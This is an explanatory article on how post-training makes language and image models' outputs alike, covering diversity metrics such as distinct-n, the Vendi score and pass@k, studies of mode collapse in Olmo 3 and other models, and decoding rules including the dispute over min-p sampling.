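# Training language and image models to produce novelty without losing reliability

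## What do novelty, diversity and reliability mean for a generative model?

A generative model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large collection of examples and uses them to produce new text, images or other data. Language models, such as those behind chatbots, write text. Image models turn written descriptions into pictures. Models trained to give good answers tend to give similar ones. When asked for a joke many times, for example, they repeat a few typical jokes, although many good ones exist. Researchers call this mode collapse. Those who work on novelty try to widen the range of answers while keeping each answer as reliable as before.

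A generative model does not hold one fixed answer to each request. It defines a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible output, and each answer a user receives is a sample, that is, one random draw from it. A language model builds the draw in small steps. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, and adds one token drawn according to those probabilities before repeating the process. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

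p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose you ask a model for a use for an old brick, and it has a 70% chance of suggesting a doorstop. If you ask ten times, about seven of the answers will be doorstops. Reliability is how likely a single answer is to be good enough, whereas diversity can only be judged by comparing several answers.

### How developers train these models

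Training begins with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that this stage used 6 trillion tokens for the open model family Olmo 3. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions or please users. All later training is called post-training.

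Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on example prompts paired with good answers. The version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning before answering was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million such examples. The model learns to imitate these answers, so their variety affects how varied its own answers are.

Further stages use judgements of quality. A reward model is a second model, trained to score outputs as human raters would. Reinforcement learning then has the language model generate answers, scores them, and adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more probable. To stop the model drifting too far from where it started, developers often subtract a KL penalty, which measures divergence from a frozen earlier copy, the reference model. The quantity to maximise is

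average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and KL is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers drawn from π. A larger β holds the model closer to its starting point.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using the reference model as the baseline. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 used about 200,000 pairs.

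Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to one prompt and scores each against the others. An answer with reward r gets the advantage (r − group mean) / group standard deviation. If one answer in four passes a test and gets a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the successful answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and the failures about −0.58, so training makes the successful answer more likely. Olmo 3's final training stage used a variant of GRPO on about 105,000 prompts, with automatic checks as the reward and no KL penalty.

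Many image models are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to real images and the model learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. Different starting noise leads to different images, so a generated image is also a sample from a distribution.

### Diversity, novelty and creativity

Diversity is how much the outputs in a set differ from one another. Novelty is how far an output lies from a stated reference set, so an output can be novel relative to one set but not another. For example, an idea may be far from a model's usual answers and still appear thousands of times in its training data. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) measures the novelty of a response, which it calls deviation, as its average distance from a set of reference responses to the same prompt.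 If the reference responses are themselves varied, an exact copy of one can still have a high average distance, so the distance to the nearest reference response would be a better guard against copying.

The brick example shows that output can have one of these properties without another. Suppose the reference set is a model's usual answers, which include a doorstop, a paperweight, a bookend and a garden border. A new list of those same four uses is diverse but not novel. A model that proposes grinding the brick into red paint every time is novel by this standard, but its answers have no diversity. Boiling the brick to make soup is useless, even though it is further still from the usual answers.

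That last case is why definitions of creativity require more than novelty. The psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out the standard definition in 2012, which requires originality and effectiveness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) traces the idea back to Immanuel Kant, who observed that there can be "original nonsense". The philosopher Margaret Boden, in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), defines creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable. She also separates psychological creativity, where the idea is new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, where nobody has had it before. A child who imagines an idea already in the textbooks is creative only in the psychological sense.

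For language models, Albalak and colleagues use the psychological kind of novelty, where a response only has to be new for the model that gives it. This can be checked with just a record of the model's earlier answers, whereas checking that nobody in history has had the idea is nearly impossible outside special cases such as open mathematical conjectures. The paper also distinguishes a creative response, which is both novel and good, from a creative system, which reliably produces such responses and varies them.

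Not everyone accepts that novelty and value are enough for creativity. Runco argued in 2023 that AI output may be original and effective but still lack the authenticity and intentionality of human creativity, and proposed "artificial creativity" as a separate term. Some philosophers object to requiring value, because ingenious fraud or torture can seem creative without being good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berys Gaut replies that a creative thing need only be good of its kind. On that reading, an inventive scam email can be creative, so safety has to be a separate requirement. It is also hard to decide how people or other models should judge value.

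### Three ways to measure diversity

Consider four invented answers to the request for a use for a brick, the first two of which are paraphrases:

- Hold the door open
- Use it as a doorstop
- Grind it into red paint
- Warm the bed with it

The oldest of the common automatic measures counts words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in the set divided by a total. Jiwei Li and colleagues used it in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) to study chatbots that fell back on dull replies; in one test, four stock phrases such as "I don't know" made up 32% of everything the baseline model produced. For single words,

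distinct-1 = different words / total words.

The four brick answers contain 19 words, of which 16 are different, so distinct-1 is 16/19, or 0.84. All 15 pairs of adjacent words are different. Li and colleagues divided the number of different pairs by the total number of words, which gives 15/19, or 0.79. Later work often divides by the total number of pairs, which gives 1. Either way, the two doorstop answers count as unrelated because they share no words.

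Embeddings address this problem. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have lists that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two such lists serves as a similarity, and one minus the cosine as a distance. Mean pairwise distance averages over all pairs in a set of n answers:

mean pairwise distance = (sum over pairs of (1 − cosine similarity)) / (n(n − 1)/2).

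Suppose the two doorstop answers have a similarity of 0.9 and every other pair has a similarity of 0. (Real embeddings would seldom give exact zeros.) Of the six pairs, one has a distance of 0.1 and five have a distance of 1, so the mean distance is 5.1/6, or 0.85.

The third measure, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, estimates how many different answers a set effectively contains. It borrows from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of a population gives an effective number of species. The calculation starts with a matrix K that holds the similarity of every pair of answers, with 1 for each answer compared with itself. Dividing K by n and taking its eigenvalues λ, which here show how the set's variation is spread over independent directions, gives

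Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

For the brick answers the eigenvalues are 0.475, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.025. Their entropy is 1.139, and the exponential of that is 3.12. Four answers therefore count as slightly more than three. If the paraphrases were perfect, with a similarity of 1, the score would be 2.83 rather than 3, because one idea would fill half of the set and an uneven set counts for less. Changing one answer at a time shows what each measure responds to:

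| Set of four answers | Distinct-1 | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed, with two paraphrases | 0.84 | 0.85 | 3.12 |
| "Use it as a doorstop" replaced by "Hold the door open" | 0.67 | 0.83 | 2.83 |
| "Use it as a doorstop" replaced by "Crack a walnut under it" | 0.84 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| "Hold the door open" four times | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Replacing the paraphrase with a new idea does not change distinct-1. N-gram measures also miss changes in meaning in practice. On a creative writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 used more varied wording than the base model but wrote more similar stories. An n-gram measure rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the reasoning version, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

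Friedman and Dieng point out that mean pairwise distance also levels off as diversity grows. In a large set split evenly among unrelated ideas, the average distance is about 0.5 for two ideas, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 embedding-based measures could correctly rank sets of 10,000 items by diversity. The sets differed in the number of categories, how evenly the items were split among them, and how far apart the categories were. On Wikipedia sentences, the average rank correlation with the true order was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for a measure called graph entropy. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, had only about half the correlation it had shown on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against it. This ranking of the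 measures may not apply to most studies of language models, which collect only a handful of answers per prompt. It also changed with the embedding model, and an embedding of writing style could not detect differences in meaning.

An effective number is easy to interpret, but it depends on every choice made in measuring similarity. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of "vibe coding" (making software by describing it to an AI model), used the Vendi score to estimate that 73 websites contained 12.0 effectively distinct designs, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.1 to 15.0. It used the order-2 version of the score, 1/Σλᵢ², which gives more weight to common designs; on the brick answers, that version gives 2.85 instead of 3.12. When only the top part of each page was compared, the count rose to as high as 16.3.

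### Diversity among acceptable answers

All three measures give high marks to rubbish. Random strings of words score well on distinct-n, and a set of broken computer programs may be extremely varied. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore propose effective semantic diversity, which gives credit for difference only among outputs that meet a standard of quality. In its simplest form, for K outputs,

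effective semantic diversity = (number of valid outputs with different meanings) / K.

The test of this idea used 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 programs drawn from each model for each task. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as having the same meaning if they gave the same outputs on all the test inputs, even if their code differed. These checks avoid using one language model to judge another, but the standard for validity is low, since a program that always returns 7 would pass.

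Changing the measure reversed the ranking of models. Models trained with preferences (DPO or reinforcement learning) were less diverse than base models by 2.29 standard deviations when measured by embedding distance, but more diverse by 1.29 when measured by effective semantic diversity. The ranking also reversed for creative writing, although there a language model had to judge both quality and similarity. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 4 work, all different, and a preference-trained model writes 32, of which 24 work but with only 10 distinct behaviours among them. The preference-trained model repeats itself far more but still produces 10 distinct working behaviours, compared with the base model's 4. In Shypula and colleagues' code results, preference-trained models likewise had more duplicates among their valid programs, but produced enough additional valid programs to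 outweigh them.

Shypula and colleagues also use a version that compares programs in pairs. As printed, it counts a working program and a broken one as different, so sixteen identical working programs and sixteen broken ones would score about 0.52, compared with 1/32 on the simple count. Their version for natural language avoids this problem because it multiplies each pair's difference by the quality of both texts.

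Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects in another way, by measuring embedding distance first among all outputs and then among correct ones only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the fall in diversity after post-training remained among correct answers, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions about format, 83% remained. A fall in diversity across all outputs could therefore reflect mostly the removal of errors or mostly a loss of variety among correct answers.

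Where answers can be checked automatically, a pair of scores captures much of the relation between reliability and variety. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n answers, counting the c correct ones, and computing

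pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct answers among 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in pass@k. Suppose one always solves the same half of the problems and never the rest, while the other has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but with ten attempts the first still scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.999. Codex, an early code model from Chen and colleagues, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. The best temperature was also higher with more samples, rising for one model from 0.2 with one sample to 0.8 with a hundred. A higher temperature spreads probability more evenly over the possible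 next tokens.

Current models score far higher on those problems, but the two measures can still rank models differently. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored higher than the direct-answer version on pass@1 (87.7% to 81.2%) but lower on pass@16 (95.7% to 98.2%). Extra samples from the reasoning version too often repeated the same solution.

Pass@k does not measure diversity, since a hundred copies of one correct program score the same as a hundred different correct programs. It also relies on having a way to identify the correct answer. With a hundred samples per problem from an improved Codex, choosing a sample by running the tests solved 77.5% of problems, while choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, not much more than the 37.7% solved with a single sample. There are no tests to run for a poem or a research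 idea, so one good answer among a hundred may be of little use.

### What reliability includes

Reliability is the chance that a single output is good enough on three separate criteria. Factual accuracy means the output's claims about the world are true. Control means the output does what the user asked in content, format and style, which for an image model includes showing the objects in the prompt. Safety means the output does not give help or encouragement that could lead to serious harm.

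An answer can meet two of these requirements and fail the third. Suppose a parent asks for one sentence on how to ease an eight-month-old baby's cough, and the model replies that a spoonful of honey soothes a cough. The claim is true of older children and the answer is one sentence long, but it is unsafe because honey can cause botulism in infants. A safe and accurate reply that ran to three paragraphs would fail on control. Accuracy matters much less in fiction, where a dragon is not a factual error, but control and safety still apply.

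Researchers test these parts with different benchmarks. IFEval tests control by giving a model instructions and using a program to check whether it followed them. TruthfulQA tests accuracy with questions that invite a common misconception. A model with low diversity is not necessarily reliable. Sampling sixteen answers to a question and keeping the most frequent one usually helps on mathematics problems, but Karouzos and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of every model they tested on TruthfulQA, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

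## Why does training for quality make outputs alike?

A single poem from a chatbot rarely looks repetitive, so researchers who study mode collapse collect many outputs. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1,130,888 English poems with 16 open-weight models. Language models also wrote the prompts, in 70,680 versions covering 15 poetic forms and 248 topics. With so many versions, it is unlikely that one turn of phrase caused the repetition.

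All 16 models used the word "light" in more than 40% of their poems. Given the same request for a haiku about prison, models from two developers began with "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine". Other habits were specific to one family of models. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, depending on model size, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Mistral's Ministral 3 models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

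The models had plenty of rhymes available, and each produced at least 9,817 different rhyming pairs in lines no more than two apart. But the most common 1% of pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all rhymes, compared with 12% in a set of 1,442 human poems from the Poetry Foundation. The most common 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of all content words used, compared with 25% in the human poems.

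These comparisons probably exaggerate the gap. The human poems are published work, and Matthews and Hamilton acknowledge that the set is small and unbalanced. As a collection grows, it adds rare rhymes, so its top 1% includes more pairs and covers a larger share of the total. Drawing 1,442 poems at random from each model would have been a fairer test. All 16 models had also completed post-training, so the study doesn't show which stage of training caused the repetition.

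Stories show a similar pattern. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using bare requests such as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words, 51% contained the word "lighthouse", and 26.5% contained the name Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studied names in stories by 20 models. When nothing was done to prevent repetition, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, about the same rate as if the model had chosen evenly among 14 names.

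### Sameness across models

Different models also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

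A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what varied answers would score. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues give that figure only as a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted answers into ideas. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs passed 0.8 about 61% of the time, even under a sampling rule designed to add variety. The answers were therefore more alike than the shared request alone would explain, but they passed 0.8 only two to three times as often as pairs with different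 ideas, a much smaller gap than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what time was compared to in 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers contained 144 different comparisons, many from a single model that answered with long lists.

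People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may have learned this habit from people in pretraining, and post-training may then have strengthened it. Neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### The training objective

One way for post-training to strengthen a habit lies in the quantity that it maximises. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, worked out which distribution a model would have if reinforcement learning succeeded perfectly. With the prompt left out to keep the notation short, the KL-penalised objective is

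Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Now define a new distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the model in training. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Z cancels when we compare two answers:

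π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. With β at 0.1, the better answer becomes about 2.7 (e¹) times as likely as the other. With β at 0.01, it becomes about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely. At 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a commonly used value, the ratio is about 10⁴³, so the model almost never gives the second answer.

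If two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model. An answer that starts out one-tenth as likely as another remains one-tenth as likely, whatever the value of β, even if training makes both more likely and wrong answers less likely.

The following table applies the formula to four uses for a brick, with invented probabilities and rewards.

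| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstop | 60% | 0.8 | 61.0% | 56.4% | under 0.1% |
| Paperweight | 30% | 0.8 | 30.5% | 28.2% | under 0.1% |
| Red paint | 6% | 0.9 | 6.7% | 15.3% | 99.9% |
| Brick soup | 4% | 0 | 1.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With β at 0.1, training removes the soup and makes the red paint more common. If we treat the four ideas as wholly unrelated, the Vendi score is 2.6 both before and after training, so training for quality does not reduce diversity here. With β at 0.01, the score falls to 1.0 because nearly every answer is red paint. At both settings, doorstops remain twice as common as paperweights.

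Small differences in reward may be a poor guide to quality, which makes the result at low β worse. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each answer and found that reward models agreed less with the average rating among answers of similar quality. Some drop in agreement is inevitable when the range of quality narrows. Still, a low β can make the model almost certain to choose the answer that scores 0.1 higher, even though that difference is unreliable.

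Some developers reverse the penalty and use KL(π_ref ‖ π), hoping the model will cover more answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this leads to a different optimum, which can also be narrow, and that equally rewarded answers keep their original relative probabilities. DPO starts from the same formula as ordinary KL-penalised training, so its optimum has the same shape.

### Collapse between equally good answers

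The formula does not account for everything in training. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with these rewards ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. At the optimum, the model would have kept its original ratio of 1s to 2s, so the training process must have added to the collapse. A correction to the rewards, called MARA, kept both numbers in many runs.

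*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse to maximizing average reward. If two answers earn the same reward, a model that always gives one of them has the same average reward as a model that gives each half the time, so maximizing average reward does not favor keeping both. On this account, the KL penalty counteracts the collapse rather than causing it.

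Sampling can then favour whichever answer is already common. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. The average reward is 0.8, so each correct answer beats the average by 0.2. In a basic form of reinforcement learning with one adjustable score per answer, the expected change in each score is proportional to the answer's probability times its advantage:

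A: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12  
B: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

A and B both gain on the wrong answer, but A also gains on B, even though A and B are equally good. This is only a rough picture of how a language model is trained, because the model has no separate score for each answer.

### Raters' taste for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper named after its prompt for recovering lost variety, locate another cause in the preference data. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters give higher marks to typical text, a reward model trained on their ratings will too. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

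r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

plus a noise term. Here r_true is the answer's real quality, the base model's log-probability stands in for how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β).

Without typicality bias, α is 0 and equally good answers keep their original probability ratio. A positive α raises the exponent above 1 and widens any gap between them. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and a tenfold gap becomes a hundredfold gap. Typicality bias can therefore make a common answer more dominant even when a rarer one is just as good.

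To test for this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable text tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model (Llama 3.1 405B) and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another (GLM 4.5).

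Suppose, for illustration, that a question has three equally good one-token answers with reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and the optimum gives the answers probabilities of about 97%, 3% and 0.2%.

Real training may be much less extreme. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer but very different for a story. The size of α also depends on the scale of the ratings, and a developer's reward model may use a different scale. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one, so part of the measured bias could be a reasonable preference for clarity. The test is good evidence that raters favour probable text,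 but weaker evidence of how much diversity this preference removes.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Training stages other than reinforcement learning and preference training could also make outputs alike. To find the stage at which diversity falls, Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, code and creative writing, and measured the mean embedding distance between final answers.

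The reasoning version, Think, and the direct-answer version, Instruct, both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data. The RL-Zero version applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
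|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning. This stage uses no rewards or preference ratings, so neither the reward formula nor typicality bias can directly explain the loss. Imitation of narrow data is a more likely explanation, because the fine-tuning examples came from just two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Both teachers had already been through post-training, so Think may have learned a sameness that their own rewards had produced.

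The Instruct figures support this explanation. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model, and Think had only 38% of the base model's diversity. Further fine-tuning on examples from a wider range of sources raised this to 62%. Supervised fine-tuning can evidently raise diversity as well as lower it, and with some data it can make outputs too varied. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the Instruct data also left out the reasoning traces and added examples of calling software functions.

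Reasoning before answering could also have made the Think models' outputs alike, so Karouzos and colleagues made the models skip it. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 32% on the HumanEval programming problems, but diversity hardly changed overall. Creative writing became slightly more varied. Most of the collapse in diversity therefore came from what the models had learned, not from the reasoning format.

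DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, which had little diversity left. We would expect the loss in Instruct from preference training, given the formula for the optimum, but it provides little evidence about human raters because most of Olmo 3's preference pairs came from Delta Learning, which pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model. Instruct's data also included pairs judged by GPT models. If a bias towards typical text contributed to the loss, it probably came from the models that wrote or judged the answers.

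The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, so the formula does not apply to it directly. On average, diversity rose slightly in Think and fell slightly in Instruct, and RL-Zero kept 93%, so maximizing average reward alone does not always cause a severe collapse. But on GSM8K, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity in Instruct, as the reward for correct answers concentrated probability on the most common solution.

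Because Olmo 3's training data are public, Hamilton and Mimno could check whether the model's stories simply repeat what is common in the data. Only about 4% of the stories in its post-training data (3,053 of 78,958) contained any of the 11 favourite words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% among the chosen answers for DPO and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. The name Elias appeared about 53 times per million words in the post-training stories and about 2,400 times per million in the stories from the four models.

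Frequency in the data is not enough to explain the sameness, and the higher shares in the later stages suggest that preference training and reinforcement learning may have amplified it. But many of the training stories are fan fiction about existing characters, while the test prompts asked only for a story. Hamilton and Mimno did not measure how often the base model used the name Elias when given the same prompts, so it is unclear how much of the sameness existed before post-training.

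### How much of the lost diversity was error?

RL-Zero's high diversity came with many wrong answers. Its variants solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. But post-training also removed variety among correct answers. On three sets of mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that between 57% and 64% of the loss in diversity remained when they counted only correct answers. On MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, 38% remained. These results fall between the extremes of HumanEval and IFEval.

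On GSM8K, the base model got about 8.5 of its 16 answers right, and those correct answers had a Vendi score of 1.7. Think and Instruct got about 15 right, with scores between 1.3 and 1.6. The correct solutions became more alike, but the base model's had not been very varied either, and accuracy rose much more than variety fell.

Even a modest narrowing of outputs can matter to a user who samples several answers and takes the most common one. On GSM8K, this kind of voting raised accuracy by 24 points for the base model but only 0.4 for Think. Think had far less room to improve, so comparing equally accurate models is more informative. On a set of algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and the mathematics version of RL-Zero were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for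 Think without its reasoning.

Stories have no correct answer to filter by. The base model's stories had a Vendi score of 6.9, which fell to about 2.6 for both Think and Instruct. An LLM judge preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97% of pairwise comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons. So some of the variety that Think and Instruct lost was probably bad writing, though these figures can't show how many good stories were also lost.

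## How much variety can be recovered without retraining?

A model's weights determine the probability of every possible next token, but whoever runs the model chooses how to draw from those probabilities and how to word the prompt. Both choices can add variety without further training.

### Decoding rules

Before each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A setting called temperature, written T, controls how the logits z turn into probabilities:

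pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T).

At T = 1, the model samples from its original probabilities. Raising T to 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a token that was 18 times as likely as another becomes about 4 times as likely. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

A high temperature also makes thousands of unsuitable tokens more likely. Truncation rules remove the least probable tokens and rescale the rest. With the tokens sorted so that p₁ is the largest probability, the common rules are:

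- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the first n tokens, where n is the smallest number for which p₁ + … + pₙ ≥ p.
- Min-p keeps every token for which pᵢ ≥ m × p₁, where m is a chosen fraction.

Suppose the next-token probabilities are 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Top-p at 0.96 keeps three tokens, because the first two add up to only 0.95. Min-p at 0.1 has a threshold of 0.09 and keeps only the first. If there are instead ten tokens with a probability of 0.10 each, top-p keeps all ten, because nine add up to only 0.90. Min-p also keeps all ten, because its threshold falls to 0.01.

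At these settings, min-p is stricter than top-p when the model is confident and equally permissive when it is not. But this difference depends on the settings, since top-p at 0.9 would keep only the first token of the confident distribution and nine of the ten equally likely tokens.

| Rule | Tokens kept, confident, T = 1 | Tokens kept, confident, T = 2 | Tokens kept, ten equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
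| Top-k, k = 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Top-p, 0.96 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The middle column assumes the program applies the temperature first. At T = 2 the top token's probability drops to 0.64 and the last token's rises to 0.10, so min-p no longer removes anything. A program that truncates first would keep one token at any temperature.

### Different words, same idea

Truncation can only remove options, so any added variety has to come from the temperature. But temperature acts on one token at a time, and different tokens can lead to the same idea. In *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues asked Llama 2 for book topics on 18th-century world history. The model's most probable first tokens included "The", "Imp", "Political" and "Age". Three of these led to the Enlightenment, and the fourth led to political and social change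 in Europe.

Tokens that led to other topics, such as "Asia" and "African", ranked between about 300th and 2,000th. Truncation would usually remove them, and a temperature high enough to sample them would also let in many unsuitable tokens. Even one of the team's examples from this range, "Second", led to the Second Sino-Japanese War, which took place in the 20th century.

In theory, a high temperature could reverse the effect of raters' taste for typical text. In the earlier illustration, that taste raised the reference probabilities of three equally good one-token answers to the power 6.7. A temperature of 6.7 would restore the original probabilities, but it would also undo much of the training against errors. With β at 0.1, training makes a wrong answer 22,000 times less likely relative to a right one if its reward is 1 lower. At a temperature of 6.7, that factor falls to about 4.5.

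### The dispute over min-p

In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed min-p to keep text coherent at high temperatures. They reported that it improved quality and diversity across several model families. Their tests included GSM8K; GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; and creative writing prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers.

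*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, re-examined the evidence and found no such improvement. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) says the project began with a Stanford PhD student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to feel that all sampling methods performed about equally well and that selective reporting could make any of them look best.

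The re-analysis found that the original human evaluation had left out data and used statistical tests incorrectly. With the full data, min-p did not beat the other methods on quality, diversity or the balance between them. A method tried at more settings has more chances of a lucky high score, and min-p's advantage on the benchmarks disappeared when every method was tried at the same number of settings.

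In response, Nguyen and colleagues ran a new human evaluation with a different implementation, task and scoring guide. They also withdrew their figures on how many software projects used min-p. According to *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, the new evaluation still showed no improvement over the alternatives.

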